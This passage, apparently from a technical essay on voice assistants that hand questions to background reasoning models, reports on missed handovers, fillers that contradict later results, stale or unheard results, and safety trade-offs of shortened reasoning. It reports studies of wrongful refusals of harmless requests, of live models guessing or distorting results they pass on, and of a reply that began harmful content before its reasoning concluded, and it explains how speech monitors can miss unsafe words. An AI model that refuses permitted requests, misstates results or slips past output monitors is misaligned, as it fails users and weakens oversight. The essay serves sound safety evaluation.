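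With the background model available, TML-Interaction-Small answered 3.5 percent of the Big Bench Audio questions incorrectly, so missed handovers can have caused wrong answers to at most that share. However, these questions are recognisable puzzles, and a telephone conversation gives fewer clues that a question should be handed over.

To help GPT-Live decide when to hand off a question, OpenAI tells developers to list what the background model can do and to describe concrete triggers, such as a request to change a booking. The suggested instructions also include a broader trigger for answers that need careful reasoning, which leaves the hardest judgment to the voice model. ChatGPT's effort setting determines which model does the background work, so setting it to High may not improve answers to questions that the voice model handles itself.

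A voice model can also err by delegating too much. A greeting or a request to repeat an earlier result does not need a reasoning model, and handing it over adds delay and expense. OpenAI also advises against delegating a request that is still too vague to understand, because the voice model can ask for clarification sooner. ConvFill avoids missed handovers by calling the reasoning model on every turn, but the operator pays for a frontier model to process even simple turns such as "thank you".

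### Guesses and contradictions

The live model may still answer a question after handing it over, because it was trained to converse and a plausible guess is a natural way to fill a pause. If the user asks about the last ferry, "there should be one around eleven" sounds more helpful than "let me check", but the assistant may have to retract it. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier findings that repeated revisions and inconsistencies damage users' trust, particularly in speech.

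OpenAI suggests instructing GPT-Live not to guess while it waits. The freight calls provide only partial evidence of whether it follows that instruction. GPT-Live was often already talking when a tool's result arrived, but Popoca Moran and colleagues did not count how often those early words contained a guess.

Srinivas and colleagues measured contradictions more directly for ConvFill, using an automatic classifier to check each filler against the reasoner's output in the same turn. Depending on the talker, 2 to 13 percent of fillers contradicted that output on the easier factual questions, and 3 to 11 percent did on SimpleQA. If 5 percent of fillers contradict the output and the errors are independent, a turn with three fillers has about a 14 percent chance of at least one contradiction.

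Fillers contradicted the later information more often in long conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, at rates between 14 and 19 percent for four of the seven talkers. The user's goal changes over several turns in these conversations, so there is more for a filler to get wrong. But the classifier may also have made more mistakes, since Srinivas and colleagues found it unreliable with the nuances of longer conversations. Their figures also include contradictions that a listener would not notice.

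A larger talker did not reliably solve the problem. On the factual questions, contradictions became rarer with size among the SmolLM models but more common among the Gemma models. Srinivas and colleagues think that differences in architecture and training matter more than size.

The live model can also distort a result that arrives on time. In the long conversations, the classifier judged that about 17 percent of the four talkers' phrases based on the reasoner's information did not follow from it. On the factual questions, the figure was between 3 and 10 percent. LiveAnswer's narrating model had the same weakness. GPT-Live also paraphrases what it receives, which is usually harmless for a delivery date, but a legal notice may need exact words. When exact words are needed, OpenAI recommends that the developer's program play the audio itself.

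A convincing spoken answer can hide this kind of error. On FD-bench V3, TML-Interaction-Small scored 82.8 percent for the quality of its spoken answers but made the right tool calls for only 68 percent of requests. Some answers probably sounded right even though the tool calls behind them were wrong or incomplete. The gap was wider for GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort (80 and 52 percent), so delegation is not the only cause.

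### Results that arrive after the conversation has moved on

Because the user can keep talking while the background model works, she may change her request before it finishes. Suppose she asks for an appointment on Friday and, during the search, says that Thursday would be better. GPT-Live can hand over the correction as a new task, but the search for Friday continues. Interrupting the voice does not stop the background work either. If the Friday result arrives first, the assistant may announce it as the answer to her latest request.

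OpenAI leaves this problem largely to the developer. The developer's program should number each version of the request and ignore results for old ones. This is easier in client delegation, where every result passes through the program before GPT-Live receives it. In the managed version, results can go straight to GPT-Live. OpenAI recommends starting with the managed version because it takes less work to build, but a developer whose callers often change their requests may need client delegation.

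Errors are more serious for actions than for searches. If the connection fails after the background model has booked a Friday appointment, a program that tries again could book a second one. OpenAI therefore advises developers to check whether the first attempt succeeded before repeating it, and to confirm a cancellation only after the booking service has confirmed it.

Sometimes the result arrives but the user never hears it. For example, a caller may say "hang on" just as GPT-Live begins to confirm a booking, and the conversation may then turn to something else, leaving her with an appointment she doesn't know about. OpenAI therefore recommends testing both the booking record and the audio that actually played.

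By default, Pipecat abandons a delegated task after 120 seconds and notifies the voice model that the work could not be completed. Most callers would not wait nearly that long in silence, but the limit may be reasonable if they have other things to discuss in the meantime.

OpenAI describes these failures but does not say how often they occur in GPT-Live. The nearest measurement comes from Heartbeat Thinking, which also passes results from one model to another and used wrong or outdated results in its answers in 4 percent of recordings. Those recordings were single requests, whereas a live caller has more chances to change the subject, particularly when the background model takes ten seconds or more to reply.

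## What shortened or delayed reasoning does to safety

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to consider whether a request is harmful, what the person probably wants, and how much help is appropriate. A voice assistant that shortens its reasoning, or speaks before finishing it, may lose some of this safety deliberation. How much that matters depends on whether the deliberation makes a model safer, and the evidence on that is mixed.

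### Training a model to reason about rules

In most safety training, developers show a model many requests with good and bad replies, and the model has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model sensitive requests and the relevant written rules, collected chains of thought that referred to those rules, and deleted the rules from the prompts. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules by itself. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the rules scored the replies.

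OpenAI argued that safety failures happen partly because models must respond instantly, without time to think through borderline cases. Fast voice assistants have the same constraint. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with a new method, was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. However, the two models differed in more than their reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much safety o1 would lose if it had to answer instantly.

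Teaching the rules in advance also saves time, because the model does not have to read them with every request. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this method on 42 teacher-student pairs, training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which resembled those they gave before this training.

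Many of these failures happened by chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, more than half the answers were safe for many of the requests that had failed on a single try. They reduced harmful compliance by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three tests by picking the answer whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This method would be impractical for a voice assistant, which would have to generate eight complete answers before it could start speaking.

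### Reasoning switched on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can measure how reasoning affects a single model's safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) both did this with harmful written requests.

| Study | Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, no reasoning | Unsafe answers, reasoning |
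|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8 billion | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | 14 billion | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | 32 billion | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The models were less safe with reasoning in all seven comparisons, although the increase from 18.3 to 20.0 percent could be due to chance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* suggests that explicit reasoning gives a model more opportunities to justify an unsafe answer.

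Other studies found a less consistent effect. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning increased the risk for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but reduced it for those in between. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared responses with and without reasoning in two Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.3. Reasoning changed each model's refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

These effects may be small partly because models have largely decided whether to refuse before they start to reason. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Across four open models, it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent (guessing would give 50). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning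 on left the decision unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds, and the fourth refused more often.

If this also holds for voice models, shortening the reasoning may reduce safety only slightly. The first fifth of the 400-token chain in the running example takes one second at 80 tokens per second, so an assistant could wait for that part and then start speaking. But an early decision can be a bad one, and Qwen3-8B complied 86.9 percent of the time on the difficult harmful requests that Ri and colleagues chose. They tested only text models of moderate size, so larger models may depend more on their reasoning.

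### A safety check alongside the reply

The comparisons above only switched reasoning on or off. Ri and colleagues also tried directing it towards safety by inserting reminders. A short reminder at the start of the reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests by 18.7 percentage points but raised its refusals of harmless ones by 7.5 points.

Yakushev and colleagues tested an instruction to check a request's safety before replying, both with ordinary reasoning and with AsyncReasoning, their parallel method. They gave Qwen3-32B 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted only usable harmful instructions as failures.

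| Set-up | Harmful compliance | Median time to first token | Median total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6.5% | 0.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Ordinary reasoning | 12.5% | 41.3 s | 61.1 s |
| Reasoning with a safety check | 0% | 32.3 s | 45.3 s |
| Parallel reasoning | 10.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Parallel reasoning with a safety check | 0.5% | 22.2 s | 35.0 s |

Reasoning alone raised the number of harmful replies from 13 to 25. With so few failures, chance may explain part of the increase, but the rate of harmful replies also rose in a second test of 520 requests, from 0 to 3.3 percent. The content of the reasoning mattered more than its presence, since telling the model to check safety first eliminated the harmful replies in the serial version and left one in the parallel version.

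The parallel check shortened the wait by about ten seconds, to 22.2 seconds, which is still 44 times the 500 ms budget. The delay comes from the instructions. In the safety version, the system's regular yes/no question is whether the model has completed the safety check, and the reply waits until the answer is "yes". The assistant is therefore silent during the check, as it would be in a serial system. These timings contradict the paper's description of background safety reasoning as working "without response delays".

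A slow refusal does little harm to someone who asked for something dangerous. The delay matters more for people with harmless requests, because the assistant has to check those requests too. The timings cover only harmful requests, so they do not measure how long an ordinary caller would wait.

Yakushev and colleagues also classified the 19 failures of the parallel version without a safety instruction. In one, the model started a harmful reply before its reasoning had concluded that the request was unsafe. In the other 18, the reply reused material from the model's analysis of the request or explanation of its dangers. At least in this test, access to unfinished reasoning was a bigger problem than speaking too soon. The researchers recommend adding separate output filters and a way to stop the reply immediately.

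### What each method puts at risk

That single premature reply is a measured example of a risk that several of the faster methods share, but for most of them the risk is inferred from their design.

A model that reasons while the user is talking may judge an unfinished request. "How do I get into a locked car" could end with "my baby's inside" or "without the owner noticing". If the model decides at "car", it has to reverse its decision for one of these endings. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* showed that voice assistants often mishandle late corrections to bookings, but its tests did not include requests that turned harmful or harmless at the end.

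Speech-first systems such as STITCH-S start speaking before they reason, so reasoning cannot affect their opening words. Restating the question is a safe way to open a reply to a maths problem, but restating a harmful request might sound like the start of an answer, and the assistant would then have to stop partway through.

A filler that seems to agree, such as "Sure, I'll look that up", could mislead the user and also influence whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues cite earlier findings that in models without reasoning, the first few tokens of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. A model that treats "sure" as the start of its own reply may therefore be more likely to comply. This effect has not been measured in voice assistants, but a developer can reduce the risk by choosing a neutral filler such as "One moment".

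The danger with delegation is that GPT-Live, the live model, may answer a request without handing it over, so the user gets only GPT-Live's judgment.

A missed handover may not matter much for the most dangerous technical subjects. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety testing, the company's safety reviewers concluded that GPT-Live without delegation could not plausibly reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A less capable model has fewer dangerous details to reveal. But helping a distressed caller depends more on judgment than on technical knowledge, so a missed handover could do more harm in those calls.

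### Refusal rates at low and high effort

Commercial voice models refuse clearly harmful written requests almost every time, even at minimal reasoning effort. Thinking Machines Lab reports these refusal rates on HarmBench:

| Model | Minimal effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 99.0% | 98.0% |

All the published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 requests. If the test was that size, the rates differ by only one or two replies, too few to show that reasoning effort raises or lowers them.

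TML-Interaction-Small, Thinking Machines Lab's own live model, refused 99.0 percent, apparently without help from its background model. The company had trained it specifically to refuse in speech, using a speech synthesiser to produce training examples on a range of prohibited topics, including harmless requests that the model should not refuse. The aim was to make refusals sound conversational but remain just as firm. An automated system also generated long conversations in which a simulated user kept testing the model's limits, to teach it to hold its position.

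Scores this close to 100 percent are weak evidence of safety in spoken conversation. A model that refused every request would score 100 percent, and HarmBench would not penalise it for refusing harmless requests. The requests were also typed, whereas the danger in a spoken request may not be apparent from the words. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) gives the example of a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The transcript is the same as an adult's, so the assistant can tell only from the voice that it should suggest finding a grown-up.

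*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report by the developers of a competing voice model, scores GPT-Realtime-2 at 71.6 out of 100 for handling emotional dependency and users who treat it as human, and their own model at 86.6. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested nine models on harmful spoken requests. Gemini 3 Flash understood both the intended action and the resulting harm in 70.7 percent of cases but still answered half of the requests. The models were worst at recognising harm to the user, possibly because they treated it as a personal choice.

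### GPT-Live's safety tests

OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live come closer to real use. One set of tests uses recordings of ChatGPT voice conversations that users agreed to share. The other uses difficult requests that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on a scale where 1 is the safest.

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real requests | GPT-Live-1, real requests | Advanced Voice Mode, generated requests | GPT-Live-1, generated requests |
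|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 improved in every category of generated requests. On real requests, it did much better on illicit behaviour and self-harm. Its score for emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for support, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but OpenAI says this drop is not statistically significant.

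The comparison probably favours GPT-Live, because OpenAI built the set of real requests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly. A new model would tend to do better on such cases even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI also transcribed the recordings before generating the replies. If GPT-Live received only the transcripts, the test missed anything the user's tone of voice conveyed.

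OpenAI ran these tests with delegation switched on, as in the public product, so the results do not show how safe the live model is by itself. A safe reply may be due to GPT-Live's own training or the background model's. GPT-Live-1 mini, which can call only the fastest background model, scored within 0.06 of GPT-Live-1 in every category. Long background reasoning may have contributed little, but a direct test would need to repeat the requests with delegation switched off.

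### Monitors that can interrupt speech

As a second layer of protection, GPT-Live runs separate checks on the user's words and the model's output during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a safer reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. These checks run while the model speaks, so they need not delay the first word.

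A monitor can stop a harmful sentence before the user hears it only if the system generates speech far enough ahead of playback. If two seconds of speech are waiting to be played, a monitor that takes half a second has plenty of time. TML-Interaction-Small generates speech in steps of 200 ms, so it may have little or no speech in reserve. With none in reserve, the same monitor would let about one word through at 150 words per minute. In practice, the user would hear more, because the first few words of a harmful sentence often don't show that it will be harmful.

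The system card does not report how quickly GPT-Live's checks act, how much unsafe speech they miss or how often they interrupt harmless conversations. These mistaken interruptions matter more in speech than in text because a caller who is cut off cannot scroll back to see what happened.

### Ambiguous requests

Trained refusals and monitors could arguably replace safety deliberation altogether, and much of the evidence supports this for clearly harmful requests. Commercial voice models refuse nearly all such requests at minimal reasoning effort, and ordinary reasoning often makes open models less safe. Monitors can catch some of the remaining failures.

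The argument is weaker when the right response depends on context. For *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) made recordings in which a sentence sounds harmful by itself but background noise, such as the sound of cooking or a game, shows that it is innocent. They compared how often three models wrongly refused with and without an instruction to first analyse the background and the speaker's intent.

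| Model | Wrongful refusals, direct answer | Wrongful refusals, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio | 43.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 31.2% | 5.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 43.2% | 20.6% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of safety decisions about speech with and without a chain of thought, and reasoning cut the errors by at least half. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the main results in the same paper put Gemini 3's rate without reasoning at 43.8 percent. Some of the improvement may also come from telling the models to listen to the background. Wrongful refusals also fell when Yang and colleagues instead supplied a written description of the background sounds. They caution that models given the reasoning instruction may no longer refuse requests that really are harmful.

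A fast refusal would not solve this problem, because these users should get an answer. Training a model to be more careful can make it refuse more harmless requests. One method that Ri and colleagues tested cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 percent but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 percent.

Context can also build up over a whole conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested models on nine scenarios in which a user is in distress, designed with the help of three mental health support workers. GPT-5.5 and three other text models met the support workers' standards in 26 to 59 percent of conversations when the user revealed all the signs together, but in only 3 to 6 percent when the same signs were scattered through an ordinary conversation. Two Claude models did better, at 68 to 97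 percent with the signs together and 59 to 87 percent with them scattered. A monitor that examines one sentence at a time would probably miss scattered signs, because no single remark is alarming.

Longer reasoning might not close this gap, but latency is less of an obstacle here than for a single question. If distress emerges over ten minutes, a background model can assess it while the live model keeps talking and change how the assistant responds from then on. Time is shortest when a single question could be either innocent or dangerous, like the one about the locked car. The assistant could ask "Is someone inside?", which takes about a second to say and might resolve the ambiguity better than five seconds of silent reasoning.
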